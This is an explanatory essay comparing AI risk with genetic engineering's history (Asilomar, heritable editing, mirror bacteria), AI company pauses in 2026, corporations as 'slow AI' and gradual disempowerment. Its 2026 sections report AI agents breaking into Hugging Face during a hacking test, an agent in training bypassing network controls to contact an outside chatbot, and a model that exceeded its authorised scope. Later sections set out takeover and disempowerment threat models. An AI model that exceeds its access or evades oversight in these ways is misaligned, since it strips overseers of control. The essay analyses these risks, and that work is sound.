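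Some of the delay has causes outside biology. In September 2025, Fortune quoted an analyst who blamed high interest rates for a shortage of money in biotechnology, which would hold back good drugs along with bad ones. In July 2026, Semafor reported that drugs found by brute-force analysis of huge datasets were about to reach the market. If they do, that will show that AI and similar methods can find useful medicines. Showing that these methods also shorten the whole process would require comparing the time these drugs took from first idea to approval with the time ordinary drugs take.

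Missing data is a harder problem. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that AI can't simulate how a disease develops if nobody has fully recorded it in a living body. AlphaFold, the usual counterexample, learned to predict the shapes of proteins from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* objects that biology probably doesn't have enough good datasets for such an AI to learn from. Amodei's forecast is very optimistic, but even he allowed several years, because he expected cells, animals and trials to limit the pace.

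AI could also speed up genetic engineering. Drexel, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, expects it to let people "speak" and write genes fluently, though he sees considerable hurdles left. Crops would benefit too, but a plant breeder still has to wait for a dry season to test whether a new wheat tolerates drought. A survey commissioned by the seed industry in 2011 found that a new engineered trait took about 13 years and $136 million to bring to market. Manufacturing has similar delays, since engineers have to build a new production line before they can learn what is wrong with it.

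Trials and approvals slow down medicines, which must be shown to be safe before they are sold, but they don't slow down someone who releases a dangerous virus. However, Naam points out that most changes to a pathogen make it a less effective weapon, and that cheap sequencing lets doctors identify a new virus quickly. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine about two days later. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those two days, because testing and manufacturing took another eleven months, even at exceptional speed, before American regulators authorised the vaccine in December.

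## Does the control of genetic engineering show that AI can be held back?

Genetic engineering has hardly changed people, partly because tests are slow and partly because scientists and governments have chosen not to do some of the things they could do. In the best-known case, biologists stopped a promising line of research in 1974, before it had hurt anyone. Perhaps AI developers can also stop promising research before it does harm.

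### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In the summer of 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a course on animal viruses that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus, SV40, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg and urged him to stop, because the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer gene. Berg saw no real danger at first, but after talking to colleagues he put the experiment on hold. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) adds that Mertz had her own doubts about genetic engineering and told Berg she would not go on.

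Concern grew in 1973, when Herbert Boyer told a scientific meeting about a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. Scientists there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee published a letter calling for a voluntary moratorium. According to *Trust in Science*, the moratorium covered experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside a cell. Nobody had the power to enforce it, but every laboratory seems to have observed it.

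The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when scientists from many countries met lawyers, journalists and officials at Asilomar in California. They agreed that research should resume under rules based on two principles, which *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out: scientists should plan containment as part of every experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk. The conference described four levels of precaution and a further class of experiments that nobody should do yet. On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to scientists if their research harmed someone. His talk frightened the audience, and most of them backed the recommendations the next day.

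The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biological research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment:

| Level | What it required, roughly |
|---|---|
| P1 | Good practice in an ordinary laboratory |
| P2 | The same, with warning signs and limited access |
| P3 | Safety cabinets, and air pressure that keeps germs from drifting out |
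| P4 | A sealed facility with airlocks, where staff change clothes and shower before leaving |

The guidelines also called for biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For some experiments, a laboratory that used weaker bacteria could have less strict physical containment.

Anyone who wanted NIH money had to follow the rules, which changed how some research was done. In 1978 a Harvard team took its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England because it had no P4 facility at home. The company Genentech succeeded first, using a gene that its partners had built from chemicals. Looser rules applied to genes made this way.

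The NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years. Scientists had made a huge number of new organisms by then, and nothing serious had happened. By 1995 most of these experiments were free of regulation, and some had become exercises for high-school students.

Regulators could relax the rules on genetic engineering quickly because evidence of safety built up quickly. Thousands of harmless experiments with weakened *E. coli* are good evidence that the next one will be harmless too. AI developers can't learn as much from a safe record, because each new model is more capable than the earlier models the record covers.

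### Why people disagree about whether it worked

Katja Grace studied the Asilomar conference for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to see whether it was a good precedent for AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), nobody had separately vetted her conclusions. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) found that the feared dangers were almost non-existent. The scientists therefore can't claim to have prevented a disaster, and their precautions were never really tested. Experts still dispute whether the scientists should have realized in 1975 that the dangers were so small.

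Grace also asks how much the precautions would have helped if the danger had been real. Suppose organisms escape about once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. This halves the problem if the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, but if one escape is enough to destroy civilization, it delays the destruction by about a month. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their designers believed.

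Biochemists and others had been moving into the field without any training in handling microbes, and the conference forced them to learn. This was its clearest benefit, though few people had planned it. The conference also helped scientists avoid stricter regulation by Congress, which was good for them, but it is unclear whether it was good for everyone else.

*AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta, 2025) presents Asilomar as successful self-regulation, because laboratories around the world adopted its procedures before governments passed laws. Many historians object that the organisers defined the risk as a technical one and left out most of the people it might affect. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and biological weapons. Most of the people who judged the danger wanted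 to do the experiments. Pollack said he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own work.

Money also mattered earlier than is usually thought. Yi notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the NIH rules while racing to clone the rat insulin gene. Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed the rules. That may be true, but the rules were compulsory at the university, and researchers there still broke them.

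So the critics and the admirers are mostly judging different things. The episode shows that scientists can pause their work for several months. We can learn much less from it about whether they can contain something truly dangerous, or whether they should be the ones to decide.

### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

Scientists followed the same steps with heritable editing, which changes the DNA that a person passes on to children. *Trust in Science* describes the steps in both cases as informal talks, a published call for restraint and then a larger conference. In March 2015 Baltimore and Berg were among the scientists who urged colleagues not to edit embryos for pregnancies. An international summit that December called it irresponsible to go ahead before there was good evidence of safety and broad public agreement.

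In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A few American scientists had known about his plans but not made them public. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

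He Jiankui's experiment shows that a norm without monitoring can't stop one determined person. More encouragingly, his announcement didn't set off a race, and Walker's count of three children suggests that nobody has openly followed him. It helps that most families lose little by waiting, since parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Even so, an American company, Preventive, said in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million from investors to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

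Mirror life is a newer case. Most large molecules in living things have a left-handed or right-handed form, as gloves do, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024) that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. They recommended that nobody make one unless strong evidence of safety emerged. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave it up.

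Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the group thought it would take at least a decade. That makes the warning a better precedent for long-range caution than Asilomar, where people worried about experiments they could do right away. It is also an easy case, because researchers gave up little by agreeing to stop. Mirror-image molecules may be useful as drugs, but chemists can make them without making a living cell.

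### How close Asilomar is to AI

Grace compared Asilomar with work on AI safety in six respects. In both cases, the risk was fairly new, hard to reason about and too dangerous to learn about by trial and error. Some of the precautions in both cases were useful only if the danger was real, though she found this hard to compare. The cases differed in the other two respects, which were who led the work and how soon the danger was expected. Leading biologists raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, while AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. The biologists also faced an immediate problem, while people working on AI safety were preparing for one they expected in fifteen years or more.

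Both differences have shrunk since 2015. Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist helped write the September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, and AI companies are now dealing with incidents that have already happened. By Grace's measures, Asilomar is therefore a closer precedent than it was when she wrote.

Her list of what made restraint possible is less encouraging. The field was small. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Berg recalled that in 1971 about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily could discuss the hazards over beer until midnight. There was little commercial interest at first, and one public body both funded the research and set the rules. No government agency has that control over AI companies, which raise their own money.

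### An ordinary technology or a new kind of danger?

Eden concludes that the risk of AI is essentially like that of any powerful technology. He compares it with nuclear energy and recombinant DNA, and cites Isaac Asimov's point that even a hammer has a handle to protect the user. If Eden is right, people can ask for safeguards on AI without proving that it is unique, because engineers already accept safeguards on other technologies.

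Eden goes too far in saying that the Asilomar measures "proved effective". He cites Grace, but she found that people followed the measures, not that the measures prevented any harm. His comparison is also in tension with his own report that agents more intelligent than their makers may be difficult or impossible to control, a problem that a hammer does not pose. The comparison therefore supports taking precautions with AI but gives little reason to think the usual precautions will work.

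Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the opposite view in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from earlier dangers because their products can copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many," he wrote. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and large facilities, but he expected the new technologies to require only knowledge. He thought shields against these technologies would be as dangerous as the threats themselves, so he saw "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous kinds of research, as the only realistic choice.

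In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) agreed that self-replication is a serious problem but accused technological prophets of tunnel vision. People respond to a new technology while it is developing, so a forecast that leaves out their responses makes one future look unavoidable. Events since then partly support this criticism. Joy thought it quite likely that machines able to assemble almost anything from molecules would be possible within 20 years, but they still do not exist.

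Joy's argument fits AI better than it fits nanotechnology, though not perfectly. Software can copy itself almost for free, and a stolen model can't be recalled. But a copy of a leading model needs expensive chips to run on, and training a new one needs a large data centre. Frontier AI therefore still has the bottleneck that Joy expected to disappear, which gives governments something to control. They will have less control if developers can get the same results with much less computing power.

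### Manheim's case against the biological model

Genetic engineering and AI may need different rules even if both are dangerous. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, David Manheim compares the two fields on three points and argues that their differences matter more than their similarities.

1. **What is open to attack.** A pathogen attacks bodies, which change slowly and have evolved defences over an immense period. AI could also attack computer systems, infrastructure, the economy and politics, few of which anyone built to withstand it.
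2. **How people limit the damage.** Health services have long experience with epidemics, laboratories have reduced accidents, and a treaty bans biological weapons. Methods for controlling AI are mostly theoretical.
3. **Standards.** Doctors know which diseases to report and to whom. Laboratory workers have a personal reason to follow safety rules, since they would be the first to fall ill. AI developers had no comparable standards and often opposed having any.

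Readers challenged the details. One pointed out that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems. Another, who had studied immunology, said that the usual answer to a practical question in that field is "it depends". Manheim replied that immunologists at least know how to find the answer, with laboratory tests followed by trials, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it. That is his best point, and it has held up well, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused trouble this year during the tests meant to measure them.

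Another reader repeated an objection from the debate over Barnett's article, that nobody can judge a comparison apart from the point it supports. Manheim agreed in principle, but said that in practice people make sweeping claims, such as that AI "needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are". He did not object to narrower claims, for instance that COVID-19 showed the value of acting early against something that grows exponentially.

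His third point is the most out of date. He wrote that no body existed to receive reports of AI incidents, but a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. This brings AI oversight closer to the biological model and suggests that some of the differences he listed existed because the field was young, not because of the nature of AI.

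### Pauses, pledges and refusals in 2026

AI companies held back some work in 2026, mostly after their own systems caused trouble. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

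On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that the company stopped that run and promised a much broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

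Amodei asked for more than this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

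Others refused to slow down. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported that month. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge in February to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

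| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Heritable editing | Mirror bacteria | Leading AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could go ahead | A small but growing group of laboratories | Many laboratories and clinics | Nobody yet | A few companies, with others close behind |
| Profit at stake | Little at first | Little so far | Little | Enormous |
| Ease of detection | Fairly easy in publicly funded laboratories | Hard before a birth | Probably hard | Data centres are visible, but what runs in them is not |
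| Agreement on the hazard | Divided, but leading scientists wanted to stop | Broad | Broad among those who have studied it | Divided |
| What restraint cost | About seven months, for two types of experiment | Few patients need it | A distant project | Delay to the companies' main product |

AI compares well with genetic engineering on the number of organisations that would have to agree, but badly on almost everything else. The AI companies' own pauses show that a developer can stop for weeks and remain in business. But unlike in the moratorium of 1974, each company stopped to fix its own systems while its rivals carried on. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, five days after news of OpenAI's broad pause.

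METR's November assessment is the best check on what the September appeals achieved, at least at Anthropic. It found that the pace had doubled, which is no evidence that Amodei's essay slowed the company. The assessment also shows what outside evaluators can learn when a company gives them access, and its redactions show how much the company can still keep from the public.

### Would a ban only let someone else get there first?

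In *Technological Singularity*, a magazine version of his symposium paper, Vinge (1993) argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Advances in automation bring such an advantage in business, war and even art, he wrote, that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Eden makes the related objection that a ban would push research underground, where nobody could monitor it.

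Biological weapons provide some support for this. Joy called their abandonment a "shining example" of relinquishment. The United States gave them up unilaterally in 1969, partly because other countries and terrorists could have cheaply copied any it developed. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that a treaty banning them came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The treaty had no inspection system that might have exposed the programme.

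Yet the Soviet programme didn't give Moscow a decisive advantage, and the United States didn't resume its own. Heritable editing is a clearer counterexample to Vinge's argument, because many countries forbid it and no other country has rushed to do it first. His argument depends on how much there is to gain, so it is weak for edited babies and mirror bacteria and strongest for AI.

Even for AI, "merely" is too strong. If one country bans the work and another finishes it five years later than the first would have, people have gained five years. Similarly, at half the current pace, a danger four years away would be eight years away. The delay doesn't remove the danger, and its value depends on how people use the time. Biologists used the seven-month pause that began in 1974 to write rules that most laboratories then followed.

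Vinge's assumption that governments would race even while terrified is also doubtful, because a country that expects to lose control of a machine gains nothing by building it first. Fear alone might not stop the race, though. A government that expects its rival to build the machine anyway faces the danger either way, and may prefer to have its own engineers in charge. It would also need a way to check that the rival had stopped. Joy wrote in 2000 that verification is harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work. For AI the resemblance is very close, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or serve ordinary customers. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This falls far short of inspecting each other's data centres,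 but a government that wanted to stop the race would have to start with something like it.

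## Is capitalism a better model of the long-run danger?

Slowing AI down is hard largely because a company or country that slows down may lose money or power to a rival. This pressure is much older than AI, and some writers think it is a better guide to the long-run danger than stories about a hostile machine. They make at least three different claims:

1. Corporations already are a kind of superhuman AI.
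2. People who fear AI are really afraid of capitalism.
3. Markets that use AI could push people aside even if no machine ever seizes power.

People often treat these claims as one. Boing Boing (2017), describing a talk by the science fiction writer Charlie Stross, called corporations "slow AIs" and in the same sentence accused technology bosses of projecting fears of their own businesses onto computers. But the claims need different evidence, and any one of them could be true without the others.

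### Corporations as slow AI

*The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 essay on the blog Quiet Babylon, starts from an imaginary AI that gets a reward whenever a person presses a button to mark a correct answer. The AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and have a machine press the button much faster. The essay suggests that we already have something similar. For a long time, the pursuit of profit may have been "proximate to improving the lot of humans but not identical to it", because firms got rich mainly by making things people wanted. Later, firms found that they could also reshape the world to suit themselves. The essay describes its ideas as "hastily thrown together" and in need of about a million caveats.

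Stross made the comparison more systematically in his talk, which Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes. He called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844. In 1553 London merchants formed one of the first English joint-stock companies, and an 1844 law let people in Britain set up a company just by registering it. Stross saw little sign that human-like, self-directed AI was coming. He expected tools that optimise themselves in ways nobody understands, and thought the history of companies was the best guide to how these tools would behave.

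The comparison depends on a mechanism with four parts. An organisation pursues a proxy goal, outlives its members, gathers resources and resists correction. A proxy goal is a measurable target, such as profit, that stands in for what people want. The organisation doesn't need a mind to do this, because the people inside it do all the work, and each of them responds to pay, promotion and rules. American cigarette companies are a good test case because lawsuits forced them to release millions of pages of internal documents.

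Cigarette companies made money by selling cigarettes, whether or not their customers stayed healthy. When studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the largest companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and agreed on a joint publicity campaign. For decades afterwards, the industry told the public that the science was unsettled, though its own people knew better. In 1963 the chief lawyer of one company, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that nicotine is addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug, but the company still made its money by selling cigarettes.

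The policy also continued after the managers who started it had left. In April 1994 their successors, the chief executives of seven tobacco companies, told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Any of them who admitted that it was would have exposed his company to enormous lawsuits, and his board could have replaced him.

The companies used their profits to buy other businesses and political influence. Philip Morris, the largest of them, acquired General Foods in 1985 and Kraft in 1988, which made it one of the biggest food producers in the world. The industry also paid lobbyists, scientists and lawyers.

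Correction was slow. The US government sued the companies in 1999, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had deceived the public for decades and ordered them to publish statements admitting the facts. The companies appealed, partly over the wording, and the statements did not start to appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017, almost 64 years after the meeting at the Plaza.

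The mechanism is real, and tobacco fits all four parts of it, so we can learn something about goals from the comparison. We can learn very little about intelligence, because a cigarette company isn't superintelligent. A large firm can do things that no individual can, such as build an airliner, but it doesn't exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Companies have also spent centuries improving how they run themselves without setting off an intelligence explosion, because better organisation doesn't make their staff more intelligent.

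The problem also isn't specific to capitalism. From the 1960s, Soviet planners, who had no shareholders but had to meet targets for cotton, diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea, and most of the sea dried up. Competition for profit does add pressure, because a firm that behaves better may lose to one that doesn't.

### Is fear of AI really fear of capitalism?

The best-known case for this view is *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, published by BuzzFeed News in December 2017 and written by Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer. Chiang discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilization to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. He used to find it odd that an AI could be clever enough to do this but lack the insight to step back and ask whether it was a good idea. Then he realized that corporations lack that insight too. He concedes that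 people run corporations and that these managers presumably have insight, but he says capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He concludes that technologists have created "a devil in their own image", picturing superintelligence as ruthless because their own companies are.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepted much of the likeness but drew the opposite conclusion. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Alexander, 2018) describes corporations and future superintelligences as two kinds of "non-human optimizers", along with evolution and electoral politics. He argues that if corporations can know what people value and ignore it, that is a reason to worry that AI might too. He compares Chiang's argument to saying that fusion power will never exist because the stars are the real fusion power plants.

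Alexander also has an answer to the puzzle about insight. A system can understand that its goal isn't what people want and still have no reason to change it. Everyone at Facebook knows that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, he points out, but the company has no incentive to act on it. The tobacco lawyer's memo of 1963 is an even clearer example.

The history of the idea doesn't fit Chiang's explanation either. Alexander notes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky were warning about superintelligence before Silicon Valley took an interest. In 1951, when there were no technology billionaires, Turing already expected machines to take control. Projection might explain why some executives found the idea so easy to believe, but even a complete explanation of why people believe something doesn't show whether it is true.

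Several of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only as a way of looking at it. The objection is mostly fair, because Chiang's practical conclusion is that companies should behave better. However, he also made claims about AI itself. He wrote that the fears, though probably genuine, need not reflect a real threat, and that a superintelligence could just as easily be a benevolent genie or a mathematician who does nothing but prove theorems. One reader replied that even the mathematician would want more resources. Whether a real system would act like that depends on its training, which neither Chiang nor Alexander discusses in any detail.

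Others say that fear of AI distracts people from capitalism. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the idea of existential risk an "ideological distraction" from the few companies that control most computing power and from surveillance capitalism, which makes money from data about people's behaviour. He argues partly that sustained self-improvement has never been observed. That is still true of a self-sustaining loop, but METR has since found that AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research, so the claim is less reassuring than it was. The concentration of power he describes is real, but showing that talk of superintelligence distracts from it would require evidence that legislators or voters who focus more on one problem focus less on the other. Some measures help with both, such as requiring AI companies to report what their systems do.

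Chiang later put his view more modestly. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he told Klein that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. This version doesn't require AI to be harmless, and it is close to what researchers who study gradual disempowerment now argue.

### How AI differs from a corporation

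A firm's power has limits that advanced AI might not share.

| Difference | What limits a firm | How AI might escape the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A firm consists of people | Staff can refuse orders, resign or leak documents | Copies of one model might all go along with the same plan |
| A firm thinks at human speed | Courts and regulators are slow, but they think at the same speed | AI could act before any human institution responded |
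| Nobody can copy a firm | Every new branch has to hire and train its staff | A developer can run another copy as soon as chips are free |
| A firm needs workers and customers | Strikes and boycotts hurt it | AI could do the work and trade with other businesses that AI runs |

Tobacco shows how much these limits matter. The public learned what the companies knew partly because a paralegal copied thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's documents, and because Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, spoke on television in 1996. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 11% do now. People brought the industry under some control, but it took decades and help from insiders.

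All four differences therefore make the comparison more worrying, but some others are reassuring. Companies can legally own property, sue their critics and spend money on politics, while AI systems can't do any of this in their own name. A developer can also retrain or delete a model, whereas no government could easily reform or dissolve Philip Morris. Investors in an ordinary company will always want a return, but developers have some choice about what they train AI to pursue. These advantages last only while people are willing and able to use them, and a company that earns most of its money from a model will be reluctant to delete it.

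### AI as a social technology

Stross thought a corporation was a kind of AI. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reverse the comparison and describe a large AI model as a kind of social institution, like a market or a bureaucracy.

Markets, elections and government statistics all condense what a huge number of people know or want into something simple enough to use. If drought ruins a harvest, the price of flour rises, and a baker can respond sensibly without hearing about the drought. The price is useful because it leaves out nearly all the detail. A language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of human writing, which people can search, recombine and put into new forms. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model learned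 from, and with the workers who rated its answers.

On this view, today's models are not early versions of a superintelligent mind. Farrell and colleagues say that adding data and computing power won't turn them into intelligent agents, which explore the world, revise their beliefs and form new goals. They think people see agents in these models because we understand the world through stories about characters, and that we make the same mistake when we talk about markets and states as having intentions. This is also a good objection to calling corporations AI. They accept that some other kind of AI might become an agent one day. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi add that from their perspective "the Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution". They mean a great disruption of society, not Good's feedback loop.

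The claim about agents was easier to defend in March 2025 than it is now. Developers have since trained models to carry out long tasks on their own, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A system that starts out as a summary of human writing can become something else when developers train it to act.

The comparison with institutions is still useful, because it shows that a system can do great harm without having a mind. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks that reduced the economy to a few key variables, paid little attention to housing and missed the problems that led to the 2008 financial crisis. They also point out that societies have brought such technologies under control before, through libel laws, peer review and deposit insurance, but only after long effort. The United States didn't insure bank deposits nationally until 1933, after thousands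 of banks had failed. If AI is a social technology, it will probably require new institutions too, and these are likely to come only after it has done damage.

### Gradual disempowerment

The most developed account of how AI could harm humanity through ordinary institutions comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It doesn't require AI to rebel or even to disobey. In outline, the argument runs:

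1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve human interests to some extent.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose much of their influence.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
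5. Economic, political and cultural power affect one another, so losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others.
6. People could eventually become unable to command resources or affect what happens, with no way back.

The second step is the most important. Institutions stay on our side partly because they need us, though we usually credit elections and consumer choice. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces faced some 70,000 demonstrators and did not open fire. A dictator with automated police wouldn't have to worry about officers holding their fire.

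Competition drives the third step, so people can lose control without anyone wanting them to. Once AI does a job better and more cheaply, a company that still employs people to do it will tend to lose business to one that uses AI. A manager who insists on understanding everything before approving it may likewise be slower than a rival who just accepts the AI's advice.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to absolute disempowerment in which AI takes over economically useful work and people can no longer afford what they need to survive. Because no single system or event causes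 this, much of the protection is likely, according to the paper, to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

Because of comparative advantage, people will always have some work even if AI is better at everything, but that work won't necessarily pay a living wage. AI's time is limited, so it pays to leave some tasks to people. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but the work was no longer worth the cost of feeding most of them.

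Another objection is that people will stay in charge if AI does exactly what its users want. Kulveit and colleagues reply that obedience isn't enough. Every company could have perfectly obedient AI and still feel forced to replace its staff, much as countries with perfectly obedient generals can still feel forced into an arms race. I think they are right about competition but underrate how much obedient AI might help people notice the problem and negotiate a way out.

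Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. They include feedback that makes things worse but hardly any that makes things better, so society slides towards disaster with little opposition. History suggests that people instead interpret what is happening to them, organise and change its course. They may also act on an expectation alone. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. Jedlička therefore expects that fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the AI itself does, which he calls a "social singularity".

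His criticism is strong against anyone who treats disempowerment as the natural course of events, but weaker against the mechanism itself, which also weakens resistance. A strike works when an employer needs the strikers. If AI can do their jobs, they can still protest and vote, but they have lost their most effective way to apply pressure. Resistance is therefore much more likely to work early, before most people see why they need it.

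### Would owning capital protect people?

If wages fall to zero, people could live on income from what they own. Humans own practically all the land, companies and data centres today, and AI can't legally own anything. Humanity might become a class of rich investors, with machines doing the work.

Britain's landowners were in a similar position before the Industrial Revolution. They held most of the country's wealth and controlled Parliament. Over the following century and a half, new fortunes from factories, railways and trade overtook theirs, mostly without violence. Many landowners stayed rich but lost their dominance, because much of the growth took place in new businesses that they didn't own.

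The same could happen to human owners as a group if AI-run businesses keep part of what they earn. Suppose people own everything at first but lose a fixed fraction of their share each time the economy doubles. After ten doublings, the economy is 1,024 times as large.

| Fraction of their share that people lose per doubling | Share people still own after ten doublings | Their wealth compared with the start |
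|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 926 times |
| 10% | 35% | 357 times |
| 30% | 3% | 29 times |

Even in the last row, people are 29 times richer, but whether their disempowerment is only relative depends on what they need to buy. AI could make most manufactured goods very cheap. But land is in fixed supply, and if its price rose as fast as the economy, people who were 29 times richer could afford only 3% as much of it as before. A loss of relative wealth can therefore become an absolute loss of access to anything in fixed supply that AI-run businesses also compete for.

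Most of the problem also doesn't show up in the averages, because the poorer half of American households own only about 2.5% of the country's household wealth. Capital would protect them very little unless governments taxed it and shared the proceeds. Norway does something like this with its oil money, which belongs to a public fund worth far more than the country produces in a year. This is encouraging because many governments that depend on oil revenue largely ignore their citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its state still needs Norwegians to run it.

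Owning capital also doesn't guarantee control of it. Shareholders already struggle to supervise managers who know far more than they do, and would struggle more if the managers were AI systems that worked faster than anyone could follow. And property is worth something only while courts and police enforce ownership. Owning capital would therefore help people a great deal in the early stages, while they still control the state, but very little if they lost that control.

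### Telling it apart from a sudden takeover

The two dangers should leave different signs beforehand.

| What to watch | Before a sudden takeover | During gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| How AI behaves | Some systems hide abilities or exceed their authority | AI may do what its users ask throughout |
| People's share of income | Could look normal until the end | Falls for years |
| Who makes decisions | People, until they suddenly can't | People approve more and more that they don't understand |
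| Where the power builds up | In one system or a cooperating group | Across many companies and governments |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and of the culture people consume, and its role in making law and policy. None of these is conclusive by itself. Workers' share of income, for example, can fall because more is going to shareholders, who are also people. A better test is whether institutions still respond when people object. Voters or owners who clearly demand a change and get it still have power, however much of the work AI does. If such demands increasingly fail, even when no particular person is blocking them, that would be good evidence of gradual disempowerment.

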